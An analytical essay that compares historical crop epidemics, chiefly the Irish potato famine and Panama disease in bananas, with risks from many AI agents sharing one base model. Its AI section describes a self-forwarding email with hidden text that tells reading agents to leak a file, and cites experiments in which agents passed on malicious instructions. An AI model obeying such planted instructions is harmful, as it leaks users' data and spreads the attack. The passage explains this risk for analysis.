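# Crop epidemics and populations of identical AI agents: how far the comparison holds

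## Clones, pathogens and copies of an AI model

A crop epidemic is an outbreak of disease that spreads through a population of cultivated plants. Three are often cited in arguments about artificial intelligence: the potato blight behind the Irish famine of 1845–1852, the wilt that ended the export trade in the Gros Michel banana, and the leaf blight that spread through US corn in 1970. In all three cases, farmers had planted large areas with crops that shared a weakness. Companies now run many AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) on a small number of trained models, and some researchers fear that a flaw shared by every agent could cause similarly widespread losses. Others reply that software is too different from crops for the comparison to hold. Judging between these views requires some plant pathology and a clear idea of what a copy of an AI model is.

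### How a crop becomes uniform

Potato farmers usually plant tubers, or pieces of tubers, rather than seed. Banana growers plant suckers, the shoots that rise from the banana's underground stem, and since the early 1970s they have also raised plants in bulk from laboratory tissue culture (Ordonez, Seidl and colleagues, 2015, *Worse Comes to Worst*). Apple growers use cuttings. A plant grown from a piece of another plant is a clone, genetically almost identical to its parent. A cultivar (a cultivated variety, such as the Lumper potato or the Gros Michel banana) may consist of millions of copies of a single original plant.

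Growing a crop from pieces of older plants can pass on their diseases as well as their genes. In temperate climates, potato late blight, the disease behind the Irish famine, most often starts each season from infected tubers, according to *Fitness costs associated with unnecessary virulence factors and life history traits* (Montarry, Hamelin and colleagues, 2010). Infected planting material also carried Panama disease, a banana wilt, onto new land.

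Corn grows from seed, but a hybrid variety can still be uniform. A breeder inbreeds two lines until each breeds true, then crosses them. Every seed from that cross carries the same combination of genes, so the plants are as alike as clones (US National Research Council, *Managing Global Genetic Resources*, 1993). Hybrids with quite different parents can also share a single inherited component. In 1970 most US hybrid corn had the Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, or cms-T, a trait passed down the maternal line in the mitochondria. It stopped plants from making viable pollen, which made hybrid seed simpler to produce, but it also made many varieties susceptible to the same form of a leaf fungus.

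From here on, "genetic uniformity" means that a crop's plants share the genes that matter for a given disease, whether or not they share the rest. The corn of 1970 was uniform in this sense, even where a farmer had bought several hybrids with different names.

Monoculture is often confused with genetic uniformity. *Crop Diversity in Agroecosystems for Pest Management and Food Production* (Lenné and Wood, 2024) defines it as growing a single crop in a given area, whether that crop is one variety, a blend of varieties or a traditional mixture. *Host mixtures for plant disease control* (Clin, Grognard and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word for one plant genotype spread over a wide area. The broader definition is more useful for crops because it includes fields that contain only wheat but are genetically mixed.

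Part of the apparent disagreement over monocultures depends on how the word is defined. Lenné and Wood dispute the common belief that monocultures are highly vulnerable to pests, pointing to wild relatives of rice, wheat and barley that persist in large, natural single-species stands. This is decent evidence against the idea that one species over a wide area must collapse. It is much less informative about a field of one clone, because a wild single-species stand can contain plenty of genetic variation, as their own definitions allow.

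Genetic variation doesn't guarantee protection either. American chestnut trees were genetically diverse, but chestnut blight virtually destroyed them because the whole species lacked an effective defence. The National Research Council calls such cases unusual. More commonly, varieties with similar genes cover a large area season after season and rely on the same gene for resistance. In 1969, two varieties of pea occupied 96 percent of US pea land, and four varieties of potato occupied 72 percent of potato land. These figures show how widely a shared weakness would spread damage, but not whether such a weakness exists.

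### Host, pathogen and weather

A pathogen is an organism that causes disease, lives on its host and reproduces there. An epidemic requires a susceptible host, a pathogen able to infect it, and weather or other surroundings that suit the infection, all at the same time. Plant pathologists call this the disease triangle. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* (2024) particularly emphasizes the surroundings. Warmth and moisture help many fungi to multiply, and the weather between seasons determines how much of the pathogen survives to start again. Breeders who select plants in a dry region, where fungal disease hardly appears, may therefore miss a weakness that makes their new variety do badly in a wetter one.

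Resistance to a disease often depends on one gene. In the gene-for-gene model, a resistance gene in the plant makes a product that detects a particular molecule from the pathogen, and detection triggers the plant's defences. A pathogen that has lost or altered the molecule escapes detection. The plant has not changed, and its resistance gene still works against the old form of the pathogen. But the new form can infect every plant that relied on that gene, which in a uniform crop is all of them.

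A race is a form of a pathogen defined by which cultivars it can attack, and it is only loosely related to ancestry. Clin and colleagues describe a simple case with three lines of one crop, each protected by a different resistance gene. Seven types of pathogen can then infect at least one line. Three overcome a single gene, three overcome two, and one overcomes all three. Montarry and colleagues examined 132 samples of the late blight organism that were alike at ten genetic markers, and so very probably clones, and found that they overcame 27 different combinations of resistance genes. Conversely, strains of the Panama disease pathogen from distant lineages count as one race because they attack the same bananas.

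How long a single resistance gene remains effective depends a good deal on how the pathogen spreads. Windborne races can make such a gene useless soon after breeders introduce it. A new race of a soil fungus may stay in one field for decades if it doesn't also spread in seed.

### When an outbreak grows

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that one case causes. In its simplest form it is a product:

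R = (contacts while infectious) × (chance of infection per contact)

Suppose that spores from one diseased plant land on 40 healthy plants before the diseased plant dies, and that each landing has a 5 percent chance of starting an infection. Then R = 40 × 0.05 = 2. One case becomes two, then four, and the tenth round brings 1,024 new cases. If the chance per landing is 2 percent instead, R is 0.8, and a hundred cases fall to about eleven after ten rounds. An outbreak can grow only when R exceeds 1, so a modest change in either factor can decide whether an epidemic occurs.

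Some papers, such as *Simulation applications to support teaching and research in epidemiological dynamics* (2022), split the contacts into a rate and a length of time. This makes it easier to see that a farmer gains by pulling up sick plants early, because each one then has fewer days to infect its neighbours.

Montarry and colleagues measured late blight on leaves of Bintje, a potato cultivar without known race-specific resistance genes. Infections took little more than three days to produce spores, and then produced between 20,000 and 26,000 per square centimetre. If one spore in ten thousand started a new infection (an invented rate, for illustration), each square centimetre of diseased leaf would still cause more than two new infections.

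Genetic uniformity affects the second factor. A pathogen race that can infect one plant in a uniform crop can infect its neighbours just as well, whereas in a mixed crop some spores land on plants that resist them, which lowers R. Whether R is above 1 matters more than its exact value, which is hard to calculate for a real field. A 2020 review, *The Epidemiology of Plant Virus Disease*, points out that no general method exists for doing so when conditions change with the seasons.

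### What identical AI agents have in common

A base model is a trained neural network, in practice a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and the network then uses them to turn incoming text into probabilities for what should come next. An AI agent runs such a network in a loop. Ordinary software gives the model its instructions and the latest information, the model produces a next step, and the software carries out that step, perhaps by sending an email or running a program. The software then gives the result to the model, and the loop repeats.

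Training a leading model is enormously expensive and duplicating one is easy. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat this as a fundamental fact about AI systems, since it lets a developer spread the cost of training over millions of instances. They also think it likely, if current trends continue, that many agents will run on a small number of similar models. A population of agents most of which run on one base model is a model monoculture. (The word there follows the narrower of the two agricultural meanings: it refers to a shared genotype, so to speak, and not to a shared species.)

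A copy, in what follows, is one running agent built on a base model, with its own instructions, memory and tools. Two copies have exactly the same weights, which is a closer match than two clones of a potato can claim. They may still behave quite differently:

- One copy may have instructions to answer customers, and another to check invoices.
- One may have a month of stored notes from earlier work, and another none.
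- One may have tools that let it send money, where another can only read files.
- The software usually draws each next word, or piece of a word, at random from the probabilities that the model supplies, so even copies with the same setup can answer the same question differently.

Because a model's outputs are sampled randomly, the same input can make some copies fail and not others. If an input leads the model into a mistake 30 percent of the time, and the draws are independent, roughly 30 percent of the copies that receive it will go wrong. Copies can also be given different instructions. An agent told never to obey directions in incoming mail may escape a trap that catches other copies, or the instruction may make no difference. Cloned plants also vary with the soil they grow in, but a potato's growing conditions can't be changed as easily as an agent's instructions, which can be rewritten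 in a sentence.

Sharing can also extend beyond a single base model. Developers adapt one model to many uses, and separate models learn from heavily overlapping training data, which Hammond and colleagues suggest could make shared weaknesses worse. Agents on different models might then resemble the corn hybrids of 1970, which were sold as different varieties but shared a critical weakness. Researchers would need to measure whether they do, because the analogy can't establish it.

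### A frost and a blight

Identical crop plants or AI agents can fail together in two very different ways, and most of the confusion in comparing crops with AI comes from treating these two kinds of failure as the same.

Cold weather at flowering time can make a crop's pollen sterile. If a whole valley has planted one cultivar that flowers in the same week, one cold night may ruin the harvest everywhere. This is common-cause failure, in which many units fail because each meets the same trigger, with nothing passing between them. Similarly, thousands of firms might use copies of one base model to pay their bills, and that model might tend to misread dates that put the day before the month. If a large supplier switched to that format, the next morning copies that had never communicated would schedule payments for the wrong day.

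A blight spreads by contagion, which is failure that passes from one unit to the next. Late blight on one potato plant releases spores, some of them infect nearby plants, and those plants release spores in turn. An email could spread similarly among AI agents if it contained hidden text directing any agent that reads it to leak a file and then forward the email to every address it can find. Hammond and colleagues describe experiments from 2024 in which each compromised agent automatically passed on malicious instructions.

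Cutting every link between the units distinguishes contagion from failures that arise in each unit separately. Isolated plants still freeze, and isolated agents still misread the date, but a blight that can't reach a new host dies out, and so does a self-forwarding email. The reproduction number R therefore applies only to contagion, and quarantine doesn't protect plants from frost.

The losses are also spread differently over time. If 1,000 agents each have a 1 percent chance of failing on any given day, an average of ten fail per day, whether they fail independently or on the same trigger. If they fail independently, the daily count stays near ten, and all 1,000 will almost certainly never fail on the same day. If they all fail on the same trigger, none fail on 99 days out of 100 and all 1,000 fail on the other day. Contagion produces a third pattern, in which a few cases appear first and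 the number then rises, which leaves time for somebody to notice.

Shared weakness and contagion can combine. Contagion spreads best through hosts with the same weakness, so a flaw that makes copies of a model vulnerable to a common trigger may also help a malicious message spread among them. But proof that copies share a flaw is not proof that anything travels between them, and people who talk loosely about "AI blight" often assume transmission without showing it.

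The National Research Council names two conditions that make any hazard more dangerous to crops: the plants are uniform in the trait that makes them susceptible, and they cover a large area. For a living pest or pathogen, it adds that the organism can spread easily and that the environment favours its multiplication. It also observes that farmers depend on breeders for a new variety when an old one fails, and that in poor countries none may be available. A popular base model could clearly meet the first two conditions. Which of these features turned the potato, banana and corn epidemics into disasters, and which do copies of an AI model share?

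## The Irish potato famine, 1845–1852

About one million people died in the Irish famine, one in eight of the population, and roughly as many emigrated. The Lumper potato dominated the plots of the poor, but Irish farmers also grew many other varieties, and the blight ruined those too. People often blame the famine on farmers planting only the Lumper. The blight also ruined crops in countries where far fewer people died.

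### How the Lumper took over

Ireland had dozens of potato varieties at the start of the nineteenth century and, according to a claim from 1812, each county had its own favourite. The Lumper came from Scotland at about that time. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda writes in *The Lumper Indicted* that it spread because it yielded more than older varieties, grew on poor soil and was reliable. These traits made it a sensible choice for a family with a small, poor plot. By the 1840s it had become common, especially in the west.

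People ate the Lumper potato because they were poor. In Waterford in 1834, the English writer William Cobbett heard that labourers hired to dig the better Minion or Apple potatoes got none to eat and had to dig Lumpers from another field for their meals. Measurements from the 1830s imply that a Lumper was about 21 percent dry matter and an Apple about 28 percent, so ten pounds of Lumpers held about as much food as seven and a half pounds of Apples. The poor made up the difference by eating more. A man who lived on potatoes ate 4 to 5 kilos a day for most of the year, as Ó Gráda reports in *Ireland's Great Famine*.

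Lumper plants were clones, grown from tubers that farmers had saved from the previous harvest. Families ate and planted from the same store of potatoes, so a ruined harvest also reduced the next year's crop.

Potatoes covered an estimated 2.1 million acres before the famine, a third of all tilled land (McGregor, 1995, *The Great Famine*). In a normal year of the eighteenth century, an acre produced six tons or more (History Ireland, *A Non-Famine History of Ireland?*). At that yield, the pre-famine acreage would have produced over 12 million tons. These totals are approximate because the government began publishing crop returns only in 1847, when two seasons of blight had already shrunk the acreage. For earlier years, *The extent of the potato crop in Ireland* (Bourke, 1959) relied on returns from 1844–46 that had survived in a Dublin archive.

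### The blight arrives

*Phytophthora infestans*, the organism that causes late blight, is an oomycete, or water mould, though it resembles a fungus and many histories call it one. Damp summers suit the disease. Wind and rain carry its spores from plant to plant, and a spore needs a wet leaf to start an infection. In cool water, a spore can release several smaller spores that swim. Rain also washes spores into the soil, where they infect the tubers.

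Europeans had grown potatoes for about three centuries without encountering blight, so growers had never been able to see which plants could resist it. Blight appeared in the United States in 1843. In June 1845 observers noticed it near Courtrai in Belgium. Vanhaute, Paping and Ó Gráda trace its route from there in *The European subsistence crisis of 1845–1850*. Within weeks it had spread to the Netherlands, northern France and the nearest parts of the English coast. It reached eastern Ireland after mid-August and the rest of the island after mid-September. Northern Sweden escaped because of its climate.

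Geneticists later identified the strain from dried leaves in plant collections. Yoshida, Schuenemann and colleagues (2013), in *The rise and fall of the Phytophthora infestans lineage*, sequenced DNA from 11 infected potato and tomato leaves collected in Ireland, Britain, continental Europe and North America between 1845 and 1896. All of them carried one lineage, which the team named HERB-1. On average, the mitochondrial genomes of two samples differed by only 0.2 letters of DNA. A single clone of the pathogen therefore caused the nineteenth-century epidemic, spreading through potatoes that were also clones.

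### Four harvests

The blight came late to Ireland in 1845, and farmers lost about a third of the crop. The loss caused hardship, but deaths did not rise significantly.

In 1846 the pathogen was already in the country, and tubers saved from the previous harvest could carry it into the new fields. This time it destroyed most of the crop. McGregor puts the yield at about a quarter of normal, while Vanhaute and colleagues estimate a fall of 88 percent. What remained was barely enough for seed, if that. The first deaths from starvation came that autumn, and mortality peaked over the winter and spring.

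The blight eased in 1847, but the potato harvest was still small because, by McGregor's figures, the acreage had fallen by 65 percent in two years. The blight returned in 1848 and ruined most of the harvest. People in parts of the west were still dying of the famine in 1850 and 1851.

Ó Gráda calls the figure of one million deaths an informed guess. Ireland had no civil registration of deaths at the time, and in many homes death and emigration left nobody to report what had happened. The economic historian Joel Mokyr estimated 1.1 million deaths. The one million figure excludes births that never took place and emigrants who died in Britain or further afield. Most victims died of typhus, typhoid fever and dysentery rather than starvation. The toll ranged from a quarter of the population in some western counties to almost nothing in Down and Wexford on the east coast.

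Emigration probably saved many lives, both among those who left and among those who stayed behind with fewer people to feed. But the landless poor, who were most likely to die, generally couldn't afford the passage.

### Did Ireland plant only one variety?

The Lumper was Ireland's dominant potato, but farmers also planted other varieties, although the evidence about what they planted is patchy. In a government inquiry of 1835–36, 21 of more than 1,500 witnesses remarked on the poor quality of the local potato, and some of them named the Lumper. Nine of the 21 were from Galway and Mayo, in the far west. A century after the famine, the Irish Folklore Commission collected the names of many older potatoes, including Cups, Buns, Weavers, Leathers, Pink Eyes and Thistlewhippers. Ó Gráda warns that some of these were post-famine varieties, and that one potato may have had different names in different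 counties. He still concludes that historians have underestimated the variety.

The other varieties almost certainly couldn't have saved the crop. All the varieties that Irish farmers commonly sowed succumbed to the blight. Belgium also lost 87 percent of its potato crop to the disease in 1845, close to the proportion Ireland lost in its worst year. Yoshida and colleagues treat the potato cultivars of nineteenth-century Europe and North America as fully susceptible.

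Their DNA evidence suggests that the potatoes lacked the genes to resist HERB-1. HERB-1 had intact genes for the molecules that four well-known resistance genes detect, so a potato with any one of the four should have been able to fight it off. Those genes were in wild relatives of the potato, mostly from Mexico, and breeders did not begin crossing them into the cultivated crop until the early twentieth century. When the team searched the potato DNA in the old leaves for one of the four, they found only distantly related genes.

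Collectors had picked diseased leaves, so their specimens would not include a potato that resisted the blight. The DNA can therefore explain why the collected plants fell ill, but it can't show that no resistant potato existed. The case for general susceptibility depends on the crop losses and on how far the pathogen travelled, which was too far for it to have been exploiting a weakness peculiar to the Lumper. Saville, Martin and Ristaino (2016), in *Historic Late Blight Outbreaks Caused by a Widespread Dominant Lineage*, traced widespread outbreaks in both the United States and Europe to a single genotype, which they named FAM-1. Saville and Ristaino (2021), in *Global historic pandemics caused by the FAM-1 genotype of Phytophthora infestans*, later detected it on six continents, in about 73 percent of 140 specimens from 1845 to 1991.

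Although all the varieties succumbed, some may have lost a smaller share of their crop than others, and a field of mixed potatoes might have rotted somewhat more slowly. But nothing suggests that a different mixture of the potatoes then grown would have left Ireland with a harvest.

The Irish crop was genetically uniform with respect to blight, because its plants all lacked effective resistance. Anyone who had counted the varieties in 1844 would have found a fairly diverse crop, but would have learned nothing about its risk from a disease that Ireland had never seen.

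### The same blight in other countries

Susceptible potatoes alone do not explain the famine. If they did, Belgium would have had one at least as bad, a year earlier. The figures below, many of them rough, are from Vanhaute and colleagues, who compare each harvest with a normal year.

| | Potatoes eaten per person per day | Crop lost in 1845 | Crop lost in 1846 | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
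| Ireland | 2.1 kg | about 30% | about 88% | about 1 million |
| Scottish Highlands | high | no figure | about 80% | limited |
| Belgium | 0.5–0.6 kg | 87% | 43% | 40,000–50,000 |
| Netherlands | 0.7 kg | 71% | 56% | deaths up 32% in 1847 |
| Prussia | 1.0–1.1 kg | no figure | 47% | about 42,000 |
| France | 0.5 kg | 20% | 19% | tens of thousands |

Excess deaths came to about 1 percent of the population in Belgium and about 12 percent in Ireland. If potato consumption fell in proportion to the harvest, the average Belgian lost about half a kilo a day in the country's worst year, and the average Irish person about 1.8 kilos. Irish labourers who ate little else lost even more. On most of the continent, potatoes supplied between 10 and 30 percent of a person's calories, so even a total failure left most of the diet in place.

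Failed grain harvests largely caused the continent's hardship in 1846. Belgium, the Netherlands and Prussia each lost between 40 and 50 percent of their rye that year, and the potato crop failed again. Bread was more important than potatoes in their diets, and the two failures together did much more harm than the potato failure of 1845 alone.

Poverty made Ireland's dependence on the potato more dangerous. Income per head was about half that of the rest of the United Kingdom. Poor people elsewhere in Europe could switch to cheaper food after a bad harvest, but the Irish poor already lived on the cheapest food available. Grain was also getting more expensive. In New York, the price of maize rose by half between July 1846 and January 1847.

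People in the Scottish Highlands ate nearly as many potatoes as the Irish and lost almost as much of the 1846 crop, but the Highlands had no mass mortality on the Irish scale. The historian Tom Devine attributes this to a smaller population at risk, a more varied rural economy, jobs in the industrial Lowlands, and prompt relief from landlords and the Free Church of Scotland. Vanhaute's *So worthy an example to Ireland* describes Flanders as a region of small household farms with an extensive flax industry. Many families there also had something besides potatoes to fall back on. These cases suggest that dependence on the potato doesn't fully explain the deaths in Ireland. They don't isolate the effect of relief, because places with better relief also tended to have fewer people who needed it.

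### Biology and policy

Historians still disagree about how many of the deaths a better government could have prevented. On one view, the loss of food was so large that no government of the time could have averted a catastrophe. *The Next World and the New World* (Ó Gráda, 2018) gives this view some support by describing the famine as an ecological disaster rather than an ordinary bad harvest. Farmers paid most of their labourers essentially in potatoes, so the blight destroyed wages along with food. Ordinary relief could keep people alive for a season but couldn't restore a way of life that depended on a healthy potato crop.

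The opposing view is that people starved because they had no way to get food, and that British ministers chose not to provide it. The government was committed to free trade and saw the crisis as a chance to restructure Irish rural society. Belgium, by contrast, banned food exports in September 1845 and subsidised public works, and its imports of bread grain doubled and then trebled.

McGregor's economic model shows how people could starve even where food was for sale. When the crop fails, more people need paid work and fewer can afford to hire them, so wages fall. They can fall below the cost of the food a labourer needs to be able to work. A labourer with some food left at home can make up the difference and take the job, but one with none cannot and drops out of the labour market.

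The government's public works, which employed about 700,000 people at their height in early 1847, ran into the same difficulty. Officials meant wages to be low enough that only the destitute would apply, but people who still had some food applied too. McGregor argues that officials took the large number of applicants as a sign that wages were too generous. Officials also paid by the task, so fit men formed gangs and kept the starving out. Earnings fell gradually while food prices rose, and by April real earnings may have been little more than half their November level.

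The soup kitchens that followed are the strongest evidence for the policy view. In the summer of 1847 they fed about three million people a day, over a third of the population, and deaths from starvation and related diseases fell drastically, though some of that fall was seasonal. In mid-August the government closed nearly all of them. A law passed in June had already made Irish ratepayers pay for relief and denied it to anyone who kept more than a quarter of an acre of land. The famine continued, and almost as many people died of hunger and disease in the workhouses in 1849–50 as in 1847–48.

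The state was able to feed three million people in one summer, so at least some of the deaths seem to have been preventable. Ó Gráda stresses the extraordinary size of the shock, but also judges that the government's determination to save money and make the Irish pay must have raised the death rate. Nobody has produced a convincing estimate of how many lives another policy would have saved. Trade policy alone does not explain the deaths well, since Denmark and the Netherlands also kept their markets largely open and had far lower mortality. Vanhaute and colleagues give more weight to local institutions, which organised relief in much of Europe but were very weak in Ireland.

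The popular story of the famine conflates why the potato crop failed with why so many Irish people died. The crop failed in Belgium as well as Ireland because the potatoes shared a susceptibility to blight. The failure killed so many people in Ireland in large part because they depended on potatoes and were too poor to buy anything else. Planting a wider mix of the potato varieties then available would have done little to prevent the crop failure, but a second source of food would have reduced the harm even if every potato had rotted.

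## The Gros Michel banana and Panama disease

Unlike Irish farmers in 1845, who had no potato that could resist the blight, banana exporters had a resistant alternative. In 1910 a researcher in Cuba was already recommending a Cavendish banana, one of a group that could withstand the wilt then killing the Gros Michel, the trade's main cultivar. The companies took about fifty years to switch. In the meantime they stayed in business by abandoning infected plantations and planting more Gros Michel on fresh land.

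### Why exporters chose one banana

Botanists recognise about 1,000 banana cultivars, according to Ploetz (2005) in *Panama Disease*. Yet for some seventy years American shops sold almost only the Gros Michel. Soluri (2008), in *Consumo de massas, biodiversidade e fitomelhoramento da banana de exportação*, traces this cultivar to Martinique, where a French botanist saw it growing in 1830 and took a plant to Jamaica. From there it spread to Central America.

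The Gros Michel has three sets of chromosomes instead of two, which makes it nearly sterile and its fruit seedless. Growers can therefore propagate it only by cloning, and breeders have great trouble crossing it with other bananas.

The Gros Michel's main commercial advantage was that it travelled well. Early exporters used sailing ships, and a whole cargo could ripen before it reached port. Steamships shortened the voyage, but the fruit still had to survive river boats, railway cars and the ship's hold. The Gros Michel had a thick skin and compact bunches, so workers could ship the bunches whole, without boxes. Shopkeepers took the fruit off only when they sold it.

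Exporters had little success with other bananas. In 1910 the United Fruit Company, one of three US firms that came to dominate the trade, supplied the Dutch government in Suriname with a Cavendish type called Congo. The company later reported that Congo was unsaleable because it kept badly and ripened unevenly. Exporters tried small shipments of another Cavendish banana, the Lacatan, in the 1920s, and those failed too. By then, Soluri argues, American buyers had based their idea of a good banana on the Gros Michel. In 1926 United Fruit had 70,000 hectares of working banana plantations, and almost every hectare was planted only with Gros Michel clones.

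### A fungus in the planting material

Panama disease, also called Fusarium wilt, comes from a soil fungus, *Fusarium oxysporum* f. sp. *cubense*. The fungus enters a banana plant through the roots and moves into the xylem, the vessels that carry water up to the leaves. The plant responds by plugging these vessels with gums, gels and outgrowths from neighbouring cells. According to *Fusarium Wilt of Banana* (Ploetz, 2015), resistant cultivars plug the vessels quickly enough to confine the fungus near the base of the plant, while in susceptible cultivars the fungus stays ahead of the plugs, which still form and cut off the water. The oldest leaves turn yellow and buckle first, then the younger ones, and eventually the plant collapses.

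The fungus infects the roots of resistant bananas as well as susceptible ones. Healthy-looking plants can carry it, including suckers, which show no symptoms in their first four or five months. Joseph Bancroft recognised this danger in Australia in 1876, in the first report on the disease, and advised growers to inspect the inside of suckers before planting them.

Banana companies eventually followed similar advice. After experiments published in 1919 proved that the disease was infectious, they took planting material only from healthy parts of their fields and threw out any piece with discoloured vessels. They often also washed the suckers and treated them with fungicide. They still couldn't establish a plantation free of the fungus. It spread most efficiently in infected planting material, but also in river and irrigation water and on tools, boots and farm equipment.

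The fungus typically survives in soil for 20 years, and some researchers have reported 40. One explanation is that it forms tough resting spores in decayed banana tissue. Ploetz doubts that spores alone could last so long and thinks the fungus may live on in the roots of weeds, which it can colonise without making them ill. A grower who cleared a diseased field and replanted it with Gros Michel would lose the new plants too, even after growing other crops there for a few years. The infectious period, which helps determine the reproduction number, didn't end when the plant died, so one diseased plant could cause new cases for decades.

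### Seventy years of moving on

Growers noticed the wilt in Gros Michel plantations in Costa Rica and Panama in about 1890. By 1910 they had abandoned roughly 8,000 hectares in each country because of it. The disease spread through Costa Rica and Suriname in the 1910s and became epidemic in Honduras and Guatemala in the 1920s and in Jamaica in the 1930s.

Exports kept growing for much of this time. US imports reached 65 million bunches in 1929, almost forty years after the first reports of the disease, because the companies could clear forest faster than the fungus ruined their plantations. In 1926 United Fruit owned 650,000 hectares, more than nine times the area it had under bananas. Not all of the rest was spare banana land, but a company that expected to lose its plantations had good reason to hold a lot of spare land.

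The fungus reached the new plantations too, and the losses accumulated region by region. Ploetz gives these examples:

- In the Ulua Valley of Honduras, growers lost 30,000 hectares between 1940 and 1960, an average of 1,500 a year.
- In Suriname, an operation of 4,000 hectares was a complete loss within a decade.
- Around Quepos in Costa Rica, an operation of 6,000 hectares went the same way, also within a decade.

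He estimates the trade's losses up to 1960 at about $400 million, or at least $2.3 billion in year-2000 dollars. This excludes the cost of unemployment and abandoned villages.

United Fruit kept looking for a cure. In 1916 it hired Samuel Prescott of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find out whether some soils kept the disease away, but he found no pattern. He also tested chemicals, but none worked on a large scale. In 1923 one of the company's scientists reported that the usual methods of disease control had failed for twenty years. In the 1950s Robert Stover, a plant pathologist at the company, introduced the practice of flooding infected fields to cleanse the soil. By then most of the best banana soils contained the fungus, and uninfected forest land was getting hard to find.

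### From Gros Michel to Cavendish

A resistant banana had been available for decades. In 1927 dozens of squatters occupied land near La Masica in Honduras that the Standard Fruit Company had abandoned because of the disease. They explained in a letter to the country's president, with 108 names attached, that they wanted to grow the resistant Lacatan there and would gladly sell it to the company if it could find a market.

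The British government and United Fruit started breeding programmes in the 1920s, hoping to combine resistance with the qualities buyers wanted. One early variety, released in Trinidad in 1928 as Golden Beauty, later succumbed to the disease in Honduras. The breeders had not allowed for differences between strains of the fungus. In 1933 the governor of Jamaica said that the destruction of the Gros Michel was only a matter of time, and that the island's banana industry depended on an immune variety that could also satisfy the market.

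During the 1950s and 1960s, exporters switched to existing Cavendish bananas rather than a new hybrid. Cavendish plants had survived as curiosities in British botanical gardens and in United Fruit's own collection in Honduras. The switch required far more than replanting, because Cavendish fruit bruises easily. Packing plants now cut each bunch into smaller clusters, wash off the sap, spray the fruit with fungicide and box it for refrigerated transport.

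Buyers who had supposedly rejected Cavendish bananas later ate almost no other kind. This suggests that the obstacle in 1910 was at least partly the handling system, which exporters had built around the tougher Gros Michel, rather than a fixed preference for that variety. Companies had little reason to rebuild the system while fresh land kept the Gros Michel profitable. The fifty-year delay therefore had as much to do with the economics of the trade as with the biology of bananas. A firm should need far less time to move its AI agents to another model.

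The Cavendish cultivars that replaced the Gros Michel are just as uniform. They are a closely related set of clones, and they now make up over 95 percent of banana exports. For several decades this seemed not to matter, because Cavendish grew well in the soils where the Gros Michel had died. The companies largely stopped funding research on Panama disease.

### What survived

People still grow the Gros Michel, though it lost its place in the export trade and popular accounts sometimes call it extinct. Magdama, Monserrate-Maggi and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative analysis uncovers the limitations of current molecular detection methods*, isolated 130 samples of fungus from Gros Michel plants in Ecuador, at sites including backyards, roadsides, abandoned farms and plantations. The plants had Fusarium wilt, so the cultivar has survived alongside the disease.

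Exporters ship only about 15 percent of the bananas that farmers grow, though people often treat the export trade as if it were the world's whole crop. The share may have risen slightly, since *Histological Dissection* gives 24 million tonnes of exports in 2022 out of 135 million tonnes grown, or about 18 percent. The rest feeds people in the producing countries, many of whom eat other cultivars.

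The fungus that attacked the Gros Michel also attacks several local favourites, including Silk, a dessert banana so susceptible that farmers can no longer grow it in much of the Western Hemisphere. Besides those exported, Cavendish bananas eaten in the countries that grow them now make up another 28 percent of world production, so a disease of Cavendish threatens much more of the world's food than the collapse of the Gros Michel did.

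### Tropical Race 4

Race 1 of the fungus killed the Gros Michel but could not normally harm Cavendish. Because Cavendish had grown for decades in soil full of race 1, pathologists came to believe that the fungus could not adapt to it. Cavendish did fall ill in the Canary Islands, South Africa and subtropical Australia, but they thought cold winters had weakened the plants. When the wilt appeared on Cavendish in Taiwan in 1967, they took it for another subtropical case. Stover was less confident, and in 1986 he warned that a tropical race of the fungus could devastate the industry.

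In the early 1990s, new Cavendish plantations in Sumatra and peninsular Malaysia began to die in good soil and warm weather. The cause was Tropical Race 4, or TR4, which researchers now also blame for the Taiwanese outbreak. Zheng, García-Bastidas and colleagues (2018), in *New Geographical Insights of the Latest Expansion of Fusarium oxysporum f.sp. cubense*, describe TR4 as a separate lineage that originated in Indonesia, rather than a form of race 1 that adapted to Cavendish. Decades of success in the Americas had shown only that Cavendish could resist the strains there, and Southeast Asia, where bananas and probably the fungus evolved, had other strains.

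The TR4 epidemic closely resembles the Irish one in that a single clone of the pathogen was spreading through clones of the crop. Ordonez and colleagues compared TR4 samples from Jordan, Lebanon, Pakistan and the Philippines with a reference strain and found differences at only about 0.01 percent of positions in the genome.

Those few differences are still enough to trace TR4's movements. They suggest that it reached Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam from China, and Pakistan from the Philippines. Samples from Colombia are closest to one from Indonesia, according to Maymon, Sela and colleagues (2020), in *The origin and current situation of Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense*. A soil fungus doesn't cross an ocean unaided, so people very probably carried it, though nobody has shown exactly how. Infected suckers can't explain every outbreak, because some of the Southeast Asian plantations had started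 with laboratory-grown plantlets, supposedly free of disease, on land where bananas hadn't recently been grown.

Growers have also returned to their old practice of moving to new land. *The Evolving Threat of Fusarium Wilt TR4* (2025) reports that large-scale growing expanded in Vietnam and its neighbours as TR4 reduced Cavendish production in southern China. The fungus then spread to those countries too.

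### Where TR4 stands in 2026

Munhoz, Vargas and colleagues (2024), in *Fusarium Tropical Race 4 in Latin America and the Caribbean*, counted 23 affected countries, up from 16 in 2018. Ecuador has since joined them. The places with reported outbreaks include:

| Region | Countries and territories |
|---|---|
| East and Southeast Asia | China, Taiwan, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Laos, Myanmar, Vietnam |
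| South Asia | India, Pakistan |
| Middle East | Israel, Jordan, Lebanon, Oman |
| Africa and nearby islands | Mozambique, Comoros, Mayotte |
| Oceania | Australia |
| Latin America | Colombia (2019), Peru (2021), Venezuela (2023), Ecuador (2025) |

Ecuador exports more bananas than any other country. Inspectors found TR4 there in September 2025, on a farm in the southern province of El Oro. The authorities confirmed a second outbreak in July 2026. A drone survey had found it on adjoining land, according to Teleamazonas' *Alerta por hongo Fusarium en Ecuador* (2026). Both sites were still being monitored in late September, according to Agualongo Cruz's *A un año del Fusarium R4T, Ecuador reporta cumplimiento del 96,75%* (2026).

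Two neighbouring outbreaks in a year is a slow start, but a lack of new cases is weak evidence that containment has worked, because the fungus can spread for weeks before a plant shows symptoms. In Israel, inspectors found TR4 at two sites in 2016, and routine surveys of nearby fields found no more. Two years later, a more intensive search found it in several plots close to some of the original sites.

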